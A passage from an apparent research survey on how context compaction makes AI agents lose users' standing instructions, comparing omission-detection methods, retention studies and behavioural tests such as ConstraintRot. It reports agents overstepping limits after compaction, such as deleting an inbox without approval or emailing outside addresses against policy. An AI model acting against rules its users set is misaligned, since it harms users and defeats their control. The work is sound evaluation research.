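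The original MED-OMIT would give almost no weight to the medical equivalent of a deletion ban. If a patient said "don't call me at work", the summary should preserve the request, but omitting it would receive a penalty of 0.1 because it has no bearing on the diagnosis. An evaluator could adapt the method by replacing the diagnoses with actions the agent might take next. The ban is the only reason not to delete the promotional messages yet, so its uniqueness would be 1. This version would miss rules about actions that the model didn't list.

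Uniqueness also avoids SafetyMargin's problem with repeated statements. If the user states the ban twice and the summary omits both statements, each has a uniqueness score of 1/2, and the scores add up to 1.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had people grade omissions. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing notes from 25 consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each transcript with the note and marked the sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An omission was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

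The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences among 49,590, and 286 of the omissions (17 percent) were major. They also found 191 fabricated or unsupported sentences in the notes, and 84 of these (44 percent) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of each individual error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions could still cause more harm overall.

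This procedure would almost certainly catch the missing deletion ban in the inbox session. The reviewers read the whole source, and they would grade the omission as major because it could change what the agent does. But the procedure takes a lot of labour. The study needed 50 doctors for 450 notes, and an agent's history is many times longer than a consultation. The two grades are also coarse, since an omission that only made the agent forget to copy Dana would count as major too.

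The researchers did have a finer scale for harm, adapted from the rules for medical devices, that combined the severity of the possible injury with the likelihood of the error. But they measured likelihood by how often the error appears in notes, which doesn't show whether a particular omission will ever matter to the patient. An evaluator of agents would still have to estimate the chance that the omitted information will be needed.

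They also found that changing the prompt could reduce omissions. A revised prompt told the model to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever", and to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes. In another experiment, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, and major omissions rose to 47. So a list of facts can help a judge check a summary without helping a model write one. All these results are for GPT-4. The authors all worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the company's own note-writing prompts.

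More recent clinical studies suggest that severe omissions are fairly rare. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which physicians found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries but rated only one summary as moderately harmful. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found a low average potential for harm from individual errors. A few omissions can still be dangerous when the average is low, which is the main reason to grade each omission separately.

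Models need clear definitions to do this grading. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of clinical details without a rubric, their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, given a rubric that separated critical, supporting and peripheral facts, reached 0.66. The second test also used a larger set of details, so the comparison isn't exact. An evaluator of agents could write a similar rubric, with an unapproved deletion as an example of a critical fact.

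### Learning importance from past summaries

An evaluator can try to learn what matters from what people have included in past summaries, instead of writing it down in advance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The method assesses separately whether a sentence from the medical record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it.

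One method scores each sentence in a hospital record by its salience, which is the predicted probability that a clinician would include it in a summary. The training data came from 5,000 hospital stays with summaries written by clinicians. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records with the clinician's summary and labelled it as directly stated there, indirectly covered or absent. A smaller model then learned to predict the probability from a sentence and its surrounding text.

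To check a new summary, the method ranks the sentences in the record by salience and keeps the top 100. A language model labels how well the summary covers each of them, and the method reports those that are absent:

reported omissions = {s in the top 100 by salience : coverage(s) = 0}

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked reports for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56 percent as meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary, and both confirmed 28 percent. When a general-purpose language model judged salience instead of the learned model, these figures were 33 and 7 percent. The version with the learned model also cost only 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much, because the language model read only 100 sentences. These are good results for a tool that helps a doctor improve a draft, but the clinicians saw only what the method reported, so their review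 doesn't measure how many important omissions it missed.

The method would probably miss the deletion ban because of how it defines salience. A sentence has high salience if past summaries usually included sentences like it, so the method can detect when a new summary leaves such a sentence out. But if past summaries usually left out a certain kind of sentence, the model learns to rank that kind low, and the method never checks whether the new summary leaves it out too.

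Suppose a developer trains such a model on compactors' existing summaries. If those summaries kept users' instructions as rarely as in Wang and colleagues' tests, about 17 percent of instructions would be labeled positive, and an accurate model would give a typical instruction a salience of about 0.17. If the summaries usually kept 60 percent of progress notes, a typical note would score about 0.6. In a history with 200 progress notes, those notes would fill the top 100, and the coverage check would never include the deletion ban. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because it would predict what compactors keep even more closely.

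Training on summaries written by people should reduce the problem, but people leave things out too. Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, 56 percent of all discrepancies were missing facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their training summaries may omit clinically important information. For agents, the best training data might be handover notes by people who knew that someone else would act on them, though even those writers could leave out a standing instruction because they took it for granted.

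The cutoff adds to the risk because, on average, the top 100 sentences included only 52 percent of those labeled as belonging in the summary. Raising the cutoff would help but require more processing, and including a rule ranked near the bottom would take a cutoff close to the full length of the history.

The coverage check could also miss instructions that the summary weakens. It counts a sentence as indirectly covered if the sentence supports something in the summary but adds a detail that the summary lacks. For example, "Do not delete anything until I confirm" arguably supports "be careful with deletions" and adds a condition. The method reports only sentences with no coverage at all, so it could leave out the original instruction even if that instruction ranked first.

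Separating importance from coverage is still useful. An evaluator can replace the learned measure of importance with a list of binding statements, check the summary for each one, and report those that are only partly covered as well as those that are missing.

### Changing a fact in the source

All these methods depend on a person or model reading the summary and deciding whether it contains an item. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi and colleagues instead look for evidence of an omission by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether the existing summary becomes less likely.

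A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given everything before it. For a source X and a summary S with T tokens, the average log-likelihood is:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, earlier tokens of S)

The evaluator replaces the chosen fact to make an altered source X′, keeps the summary the same, and calculates:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

If the summary states the fact, it contradicts the altered source, so its likelihood should fall and Δ should be positive. If the summary omits the fact, the change should make little difference. In one example, the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. Changing this to "two thirds" makes a summary that says "nearly three quarters" less likely, but has less effect on the likelihood of one that says "a large share".

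For the inbox session, the evaluator could replace the ban with "delete whatever you like without asking". To use invented numbers, the score of a summary that kept the ban might fall from −1.20 to −1.32, a Δ of 0.12, while the score of one that omitted it might stay at −1.15, a Δ of zero.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method with four open models on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries. When they averaged over several replacements for each fact, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at separating complete summaries from those with an omission, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternative they tried, a small model that judged whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.64. The method's score fell almost to chance when they used replacements that belonged to other examples, so the effect depended on changing the right fact.

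However, rewording the fact without altering its meaning also changed the summary's likelihood. Subtracting this effect lowered the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62. Much of the original signal may therefore have come from matching words, so a ban that the summary paraphrased could look like one it had omitted.

Length will probably also be a problem. The researchers used at most 3,500 characters of each source, which is a tiny part of an agent's history. Because Δ is an average over the whole summary, a short rule has little effect on it. If altering the source lowered the log-probability of each of the ban's eight tokens by 3, Δ would be 0.24 for a 100-token summary but only 0.012 for a 2,000-token one. Scoring only the most relevant sentence would avoid this dilution, but finding that sentence takes most of the work needed to check for the ban directly.

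The method could therefore provide a second check on whether a summary retained the ban, but it couldn't discover that the ban existed, because the evaluator has to choose the fact in advance. The evaluator also needs access to the model's token probabilities. In the researchers' own tests, deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, so evaluators wouldn't need to invent alternatives.

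### Questioning the agent after compaction

An evaluator can also question the agent about its history without reading the summary. This is the only one of these approaches that would work with OpenAI's encrypted compaction.

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Factory makes a coding agent, and it compared its own compaction method with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was testing its own product. The data came from real software-engineering sessions with more than 36,000 messages in total. At each point where compaction occurred, Factory wrote four questions, or probes, based on the history that the agent could no longer see:

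| Probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall | "What was the original error message?" |
| Artifact | "Which files have we modified?" |
| Continuation | "What should we do next?" |
| Decision | "What did we decide?" about an issue discussed earlier |

The agent answered from its compacted context, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six qualities without being told which method had produced them. In one session, the user reported a login error. An answer that gave the exact error code and address scored 4.8, while one that mentioned only "an authentication issue" scored 3.2.

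Factory's method had the highest average, at 3.70, followed by Anthropic's at 3.44 and OpenAI's at 3.35. All three scored lowest, between 2.19 and 2.45, on tracking which files the agent had created, changed or read. This result is useful to developers and doesn't favour Factory much. The overall ranking deserves more caution, because Factory chose the questions and the qualities to grade, and its summaries have dedicated sections for files and decisions.

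The probes mainly test whether the agent can continue its task, which it can do even if the summary omits the deletion ban. Asked what to do next, the inbox agent would answer "Delete the 230 promotional messages, then send the landlord's reply". A judge could reasonably give this answer full marks for continuity. A recall probe would expose the omission only if it happened to be about the ban.

All three methods scored between 4.92 and 4.99 on "instruction following", one of the six qualities. These scores don't show that users' instructions survived compaction. Although Factory says the score catches cases where compaction lost the user's requirements, its table defines the quality as following the probe's format. One criterion does cover "stated constraints", but the judge receives only the probe, the answer, the compacted context and sometimes a correct answer. If compaction has removed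 a user's constraint, the judge will usually have no evidence that the user ever stated it.

Probes would be much more informative if the evaluator wrote one for each binding statement in the inventory. Asking "Did the user tell you not to delete anything without confirmation?" supplies the missing rule, so a cautious agent might say yes without remembering it. "What did the user say about deleting messages?" gives less away. Asking the same question of agents whose users never mentioned deletion would show how often they invent a restriction, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake a lucky guess for memory.

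## Measuring whether instructions survive in the summary

Retention is the share of binding statements that a reader could still recover from the compacted history:

retention = statements recoverable from the summary / statements in the inventory

Suppose a summary of the inbox session keeps the deletion ban and the instruction to copy Dana, but omits the newsletter permission and the promise about the invoices. Its retention is 2/4, or 50 percent.

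Three studies from 2026 measured retention on a larger scale and found rates of 17, 53 and 81 percent. All three figures can be right, because the studies compacted different kinds of text by different amounts, used different models, and counted different things.

### Planting instructions in long histories

The lowest figure comes from CONPACT, a test suite by Wang and colleagues (called COMPINT in the first version of their paper). They add an instruction to a long history, run a compactor on the history, and check whether the summary still contains the instruction.

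The instructions are what the researchers call side constraints. A side constraint isn't part of the user's task, is meant to govern the rest of the session, and has no use after the session ends. For example, a user might ask the agent to email Sarah about being late and, from then on, to show every draft before sending it. The email is the task, and the rule about drafts is the side constraint. The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, three for each of the five types described earlier.

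Each instruction went into 50 histories from each of three sources, which gives 750 trials for each combination of compactor and source. Each history was about 100,000 tokens long.

| Source | Contents | User turns per history | Recordings joined to make one history |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People's conversations with ChatGPT | 257 | 128 |
| Hermes Agent | Sessions of a tool-using agent | 9 | 7 |
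| OpenResearcher | One long web-research task | 1 | 1 |

Most of the chats and agent sessions were too short, so the researchers joined them into longer histories. A program started with one chat or session and repeatedly added the unused one whose subject was closest to those it had already joined. A WildChat history still contains more than a hundred separate conversations.

In the main test, the instruction appeared once, in the first user message, introduced by "For the rest of this session". GPT-5.4 then judged whether a reader of the compacted text could recover the instruction as a rule for the session. A paraphrase counted, but a vague reference to the same theme did not.

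| Compactor | Agent sessions | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
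| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The plain average of these 24 results is 17 percent, but it depends heavily on the choice of compactors. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, averages 50 percent, while the others average 6 percent. It did better despite having longer histories, at 220,000 tokens, but it had only 300 trials per source. Testing it cost about $800, which helps explain why the other compactors are cheaper methods and open models.

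The Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, helped a lot with agent sessions and research. In the chats it did worse than Anthropic's short paragraph, and with GPT-5.4-mini retention fell from 28.3 to 6.7 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that retention is low in the chats because the instruction is many turns away and the conversation is less coherent. A compactor could also reasonably treat an instruction from the first of 128 conversations as applying only to that conversation. It is unclear why a heading for constraints would lower retention further.

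### What helps a planted instruction survive

The main test put the instruction in the place where compactors were most likely to lose it. The researchers also tried the middle and last user turns, and histories of half the length. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on agent sessions:

| Position of the instruction | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
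| First user turn | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user turn | 70% | 57% |
| Last user turn | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to distance. The request for a summary comes right after the history, so earlier instructions are farther from it. Halving the history brings the first turn much closer to the request but barely moves the last one, and the gain is likewise largest for instructions in the first turn and smallest for those in the last.

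Summary length could also be part of the cause, because compactors write about the same amount however long the history is. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens on average for agent sessions of 10,000 tokens and 857 for sessions of 100,000, so compression rose from about 15-fold to 117-fold. Across the study, compaction at 100,000 tokens shortened the history 182-fold on average. Each part of a longer history therefore gets less room in the summary. But if that were the main cause, instructions in the last turn should also have been lost more often in the longer histories, and they weren't.

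The experiment covered only single compactions, so it can't show whether agents should compact earlier over a whole session. Compacting earlier would also mean compacting more often. If an instruction from the first turn had a 59 percent chance of surviving each of two compactions, and the two were independent, it would survive both 35 percent of the time, almost the same as the 36 percent for a single compaction at twice the length.

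Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive by changing its wording. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 9.1 percent of instructions in agent sessions when the instructions had no introductory phrase. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5 percent, adding "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0 percent, and adding both raised it to 24.1 percent. Summer Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", had neither phrase.

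Repeating the instruction also helped. In the chats, retention rose quickly between one and ten mentions, then levelled off at around thirty mentions, which is more than most users would give.

Retention varied somewhat with the type of instruction. Averaged over the sources, compactors that used a language model tended to be best at retaining preferences, such as giving measurements in metric units, and every compactor did worst on instructions about process, such as searching the web first. Even for preferences, the best average retention rate among the open models was 36 percent. Each type had only three instructions, though, so one that was unusually easy to overlook could have shifted the result for its type.

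The researchers also added two sentences to Anthropic's prompt, asking the compactor to preserve every session-level constraint along with its conditions and details. In the chats, retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, but both models still lost most of the instructions. A separate tool that recorded instructions as the user gave them retained over 90 percent.

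### Instructions written by real users

To check that these losses weren't caused by the planting, Wang and colleagues looked for constraints that already existed in recorded sessions. They used two collections of coding agents' attempts to fix problems reported on GitHub. A keyword search for phrases such as "do not", "unchanged" and "out of scope" found 1,610 candidate paragraphs. The researchers then used models to pick out the paragraphs that contained a constraint, and checked the selection by hand. This left 126 constraints, each in a history of about 104,000 tokens. One was to ignore errors about failing to send tracing information.

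| Compactor | Retention of the 126 natural constraints |
|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 17.5% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 28.6% |

No compactor retained more than 28.6 percent of the instructions that were not planted, so the loss is not an artifact of planting. But the six compactors retained about 20 percent of these instructions on average, compared with 6 percent of planted ones.

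The result for the crudest method, which keeps only the last five turns, suggests one reason. The constraint was in the user's opening prompt, so this method could score 17.5 percent only if something near the end of the session repeated the constraint. The agents could see these constraints as they worked, and Wang and colleagues note that the agents sometimes restated them. Planted instructions were never repeated because nobody in those histories had seen them.

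The definition was also broader here. It included restrictions on the code to be delivered, which a compactor may keep because they look like part of the task.

### Safety rules over five rounds

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each further compaction can only discard more. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how quickly rules disappear when a model compacts the same text repeatedly. They took 20 configurations that programmers had written for coding agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress each one to half its length, five times in a row. The prompt came from Claude Code's command for compacting a session and told the model to keep every safety rule and procedural command word for word.

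A classifier first labeled the safety rules in each configuration. A key-token test then checked whether the important words of each rule were still in the output. Outputs over their length limit were truncated before scoring, so a rule that appeared only past the limit counted as lost.

The key-token test is quick and needs no model judge, but it can miss cases where a summary weakens a rule. For example, a user might write "do not delete anything until I confirm each batch", and the summary might say "do not delete anything until the user confirms". The words "not", "delete" and "confirm" are all present, but a single confirmation appears to cover the whole inbox. When people checked a sample, they judged that 28 percent of the rules the test had marked as preserved were weakened, mostly in the most heavily compressed summaries. The recall figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

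After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules remained. After five, 10 percent did. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this drop the Compaction Cliff.

Losing nearly half the rules in the first round is a poor result for such gentle compression with such an explicit prompt. In a larger sample of 50 configurations, keeping the first half of the text preserved 50 percent of the rules. The model did much better with procedural commands, retaining 83 percent. Three other models, including the larger Claude Opus 4.7, retained 45 to 52 percent of the safety rules. The paper's discussion gives a lower range of 19 to 42 percent for a single round, which doesn't match its table, so the 53 percent figure is best treated as approximate.

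Heavier compression in a single step lost more:

| Target length | Safety rules retained by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% of the original | 53% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 10% | 24% |

If every rule had the same 53 percent chance of surviving each round, independently of earlier rounds, the share left after five would be:

0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04

The observed share was 0.10, more than twice as high. Rules that survived the first round survived each later round about 66 percent of the time on average, since 0.53 × 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.10.

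The simplest explanation is that some rules are easier to keep than others. Suppose half the rules have a 72 percent chance of surviving each round and the other half a 34 percent chance. On average, 53 percent survive the first round. After five rounds, the share is (0.72⁵ + 0.34⁵)/2, or about 10 percent, and nearly all the survivors come from the first group. These chances are invented, and other mixtures would fit equally well, but the example shows why an evaluator can't estimate retention over a long session by measuring one compaction and raising that survival rate to a power.

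Five rounds in this experiment also differ from five compactions in a working session. The experiment halves a text five times without adding anything, which leaves about 3 percent of it. An agent's summary doesn't keep shrinking like this, because each compaction adds new work to it. And some harnesses, including Claude Code, reload the main configuration file after each compaction. The experiment shows how models treat rules when they compress text, but it doesn't measure how often agents lose the rules in their configuration files.

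*TraceLab* (2026) examined 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found that 9.7 percent had at least one compaction. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1 percent had 33 or more. Losses over many rounds therefore matter mainly for a small group of very long sessions, which people are also least likely to watch closely.

An instruction missing from one summary can reappear in a later one if the agent comes across it again elsewhere. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent saw ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the experimenter then deleted. During a long run with many compactions, one of the agent's own searches happened to return the facts to its context. All ten appeared in the next two summaries but were gone again after one more compaction. The test used facts rather than instructions, but it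 suggests that a reminder may last for only a few compactions. It also suggests that items that appear together can disappear together, so losing ten rules from one list may amount to a single failure.

### Losses in working sessions

Salle and colleagues studied summaries that agents wrote during real work. One of their tests used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original program into the submission, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarization prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary separately and counted a rule as kept only if it appeared explicitly in the summary.

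| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 31% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 64% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 80% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 88% |

These losses aren't independent from one compaction to the next either. If 69 percent of the rules had survived each compaction independently, less than 3 percent would have remained after the tenth, but 36 percent did.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each summary builds on earlier ones that have already lost rules. That is surely part of it, but the table also combines models that omit rules at very different rates. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models also compacted roughly three and six times as often as Opus, so the later rows probably come mostly from the models that lose the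 most rules. Consistent with this, the last figure is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average. The rise within any one model is likely to be less steep.

The highest retention figure comes from the same paper, but from the SWE-chat sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. About 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code.

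Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation before the compaction and listed the user's instructions that still applied, with a quotation for each. This produced 269 instructions, about six per session. A second step compared each instruction with the next summary, and 81 percent had survived. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the survival rate was 75.5 percent.

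The summaries lost 6.2 percent of feature requirements, 35.9 percent of process instructions and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions. With the second judge, the loss rate was higher for process instructions than for scope exclusions, but both rates were still much higher than the rate for feature requirements. The figure for process instructions is rough because there were only 39 of them.

Feature requirements were the largest category, with 96 of the 269 instructions, and they raised the overall average retention. Retention was about 64 percent for instructions about conduct, which matter most for safety.

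### Why 17, 53 and 81 percent are compatible

| | CONPACT | Compaction Cliff | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 17% | 53% after one round | 81% |
| Text | Recorded chats, agent sessions and research, mostly stitched | Configurations for coding agents | Real coding sessions |
| Compression | About 182-fold | 2-fold | Whatever the agent used |
| Compactor | Eight, six of them simple methods or open models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly the programmers' own Claude Code |
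| What counted | A planted instruction about conduct | Safety rules | Any user instruction still in force, including product requirements |
| Chance of a later reminder | None | None | Considerable |

The choice of compactor and prompt could account for the whole difference. Retention in CONPACT ranged from 0 to 98 percent on the same research tasks. The SWE-chat summaries probably had an advantage. According to *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, an analysis of the program's source code, Claude Code's summary has nine sections, one of which covers all the user's messages. A compactor that works through every user message is much less likely to miss an instruction than one that writes a short account of progress.

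Compression has a smaller but clear effect. Sonnet's retention fell from 53 to 24 percent when the target length of the summary dropped from half the original to a tenth. A 182-fold compression leaves about half a percent of the text, so lower retention in CONPACT is unsurprising. But retention doesn't depend only on the amount of compression, since GPT-5.4-mini retained 98 percent of the instructions in research histories of 220,000 tokens.

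The results depend almost as much on which instructions the researchers counted. If Salle and colleagues had counted only instructions about conduct, as CONPACT mostly does, their 81 percent would have been about 64 percent. They also included instructions from any point before the compaction, whereas CONPACT's main test used only instructions in the first message. gpt-oss-120b retained less than half as many instructions from the first message as from the last message.

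Reminders probably widen the gap further. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They didn't count how many of these messages repeated an earlier instruction, but some must have. A user who writes "I told you not to touch the tests" puts the rule back near the end of the history, where compactors are most likely to keep it. Instructions that the agent has followed without trouble are most at risk, because the user has had no reason to repeat them. The deletion ban in the inbox session is one of these, since the agent had not yet tried to delete anything when the harness compacted the history.

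None of the three figures can therefore serve as a general rate of loss. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will lose a user's instructions has to test the compactor, prompt and kind of session that the agent uses.

### Planted and natural instructions as test material

Such a test can use planted instructions or ones that users gave in real sessions. With planted instructions, the evaluator knows exactly what the summary should contain. The evaluator can also change an instruction's position or wording while keeping everything else the same, and the findings on position and framing depend on this. In real sessions, an instruction's position, type and importance vary together, so a difference between early and late instructions could have many causes.

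The main weakness is that the rest of the history doesn't reflect the planted instruction. In CONPACT, a user might ask for replies only in bullet points, and the assistant would answer in paragraphs for a hundred turns without the user complaining. A compactor could reasonably drop the instruction because the user no longer seems to care about it. The instructions can also be out of place, such as a preference for certain research papers in a session about fixing code. Both problems would make compactors more likely to drop planted instructions than real ones.

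The 750 trials per source also use only 15 instructions, repeated 50 times each, so they give a precise estimate for those 15 but a much less certain one for instructions in general.

Naturally occurring instructions come with realistic context, but researchers have to find them first. The keyword search favoured explicit wording, and 89 of the 126 constraints it found contained words such as "don't" or "never". It would have missed a restriction phrased as a plain fact. Salle and colleagues told their model to prefer precision over completeness, so their inventory probably also lacks subtle instructions, which compactors may be more likely to lose. The sources are also narrow, since GitHub reports are written for any programmer who might fix the problem, and the SWE-chat sessions come from programmers who were willing to publish their work. Neither source shows how people instruct an agent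 that handles their email.

A better approach is to plant the instruction before the session begins and let the agent work under it. ProgramBench does this because its rules are part of the task, so the evaluator knows them in advance. The laboratory inbox that Wang and colleagues built to reproduce Yue's case also does this. The agent read several hundred emails under an instruction not to act until told, and had deleted nothing when compaction began. Only 5 of the 20 summaries (25 percent) preserved the instruction, compared with 36 percent for the same model and prompt in CONPACT's agent sessions. Twenty summaries of one instruction can't establish a rate, but they suggest that planting instructions in recorded histories doesn't always exaggerate how often they are lost.

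Running live sessions takes more resources than editing recorded ones, and each run tests only the few instructions the evaluator gave at the start. A practical compromise is to compare compactors on planted instructions, where small differences are easiest to measure, and then check the best ones in live sessions.

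## Measuring what the agent does after an instruction is lost

An evaluator can also test the agent's behavior without reading the summary. Usually, the evaluator gives the agent a chance to break the rule after compaction and records whether it does. The compliance rate is the share of these trials in which the agent's answer or action follows the rule.

### The case for each measure

Compliance is closer than retention to what users care about. An agent may ask before deleting even if its summary omits the deletion ban, or delete anyway even if the summary includes it, and retention gives the wrong impression in both cases. Watching the agent can also reveal damage that a checklist of instructions would miss. In one session from Wang and colleagues' laboratory inbox, the summary dropped the user's instruction to wait and also turned a request for deletion suggestions into a task of deleting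 promotional and spam email. A checklist would record only the missing instruction, though the changed goal may have done as much harm. Behavioural tests also work on encrypted summaries, and nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase is close enough to the original instruction.

Reading the summary can catch omissions that a behavioural test misses, because the test covers only the situations it creates. Woolford and Suzuki describe a summary as a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. Running the agent once checks that prediction against only one way the session could continue, while comparing the summary with an inventory covers every instruction, including those that don't come up in that run.

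Behaviour is also a noisier measure than the text of the summary. If an agent that has lost a rule breaks it in 5 percent of runs, twenty runs would produce no violations 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), whereas reading the summary once would show that the rule was gone. A compliance rate also applies only to one combination of compactor and agent, so the evaluator has to repeat the test when either changes.

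### ConstraintRot

The most controlled behavioural test is Chen's ConstraintRot. Each run begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work then fills the history until the harness compacts it, and a user asks for something the rule prohibits. The request contains all the information the agent needs, and the agent must respond with a single tool call, so it has no reason to refuse except the rule or its own caution. A program, rather than a model judge, then checks the call for the prohibited effect, such as a recipient at an outside address, which makes the scoring repeatable.

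The main experiment had 1,323 runs: seven models, nine tasks, three repetitions and seven conditions. Each condition therefore had 189 runs, or 27 per model. Three of the conditions show the effect of ordinary compaction:

| What the agent had been given | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| The rule, in the full history | 0% |
| A summary of a history that contained the rule | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

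The last row is the baseline, so a compactor that lost every rule could still appear to have a 53 percent compliance rate.

The 30 percent is an average of very different results. After compaction, the violation rate was 0 percent for GLM-5.1, 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 59 percent for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. In a larger experiment with five of the models and six repetitions, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 43.

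The rise also depended on the type of rule. It was 50 points for the five company policies and 6 points for the four safety norms. The largest rise, 67 points, was for a policy of writing emails only in English, and there was no rise for a ban on disabling audit logs. Models learn in training to refuse many dangerous requests, but training can't teach them that a particular company has a $100 spending limit.

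A test that used only safety norms would therefore have found almost no effect, even if the summaries had dropped all of them. It is better to test rules that agents often break when they have never seen them. For the inbox agent, the instruction to copy Dana is a better choice than a ban on sending the user's passwords to strangers, because no model would copy Dana by default.

Chen also gave the compactors a tight word limit, so 30 percent isn't an estimate of how often working agents break rules. When Chen varied the limit, summaries of up to 300 words kept 88 percent of the rules, and agents broke rules in 7 percent of runs. Summaries of up to 15 words kept 23 percent of the rules, and agents broke rules in 28 percent of runs. Repeated compaction had a larger effect, raising the violation rate to 78 percent after four rounds.

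The effect of compaction also depended on where the policy appeared. In a test with three models and the five company policies, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Compaction did not raise violations when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

### Did the missing rule cause the violations?

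Chen used a model judge to sort compacted histories by whether they still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the history kept it, but they broke it in 38 percent of the 315 runs where the history lost it. Two thirds of these runs came from conditions in which Chen had deliberately added material to push the rule out. But a smaller check, in which three judges voted on 81 compacted runs, gave nearly the same result, with no violations in the 18 runs that kept the rule and violations in 40 percent of the 63 that lost it.

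These figures could still be misleading because the same model wrote the summary and acted on it. A model that writes careful summaries may also be a careful agent, so keeping the rule in the summary and behaving well could go together even if neither caused the other.

Chen addresses this problem by comparing two summaries that differed only in whether they included the rule. Restoring the rule cut GLM-5.1's violations from 60 percent of runs to zero. GLM-5.1 also had no violations when it could see the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so a history of that length didn't cause the failures by itself. Both results are for one model, and 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's history.

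Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, using the five company policies and 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's perfect score in the main experiment evidently depended heavily on its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's instead, it broke the rules in 8 of 15 runs.

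The choice of summarizer affected violation rates about twice as much as the choice of agent, but both made a large difference. Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent doesn't is therefore too strong. Averaged across the agents, violation rates ranged from 9 percent with GLM's summaries to 60 percent with DeepSeek's. Averaged across the summarizers, they ranged from 29 percent with Claude as the agent to 55 percent with DeepSeek. With DeepSeek's summaries, the DeepSeek agent broke the rules in 14 of 15 runs and the Claude agent in 5.

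### The laboratory inbox

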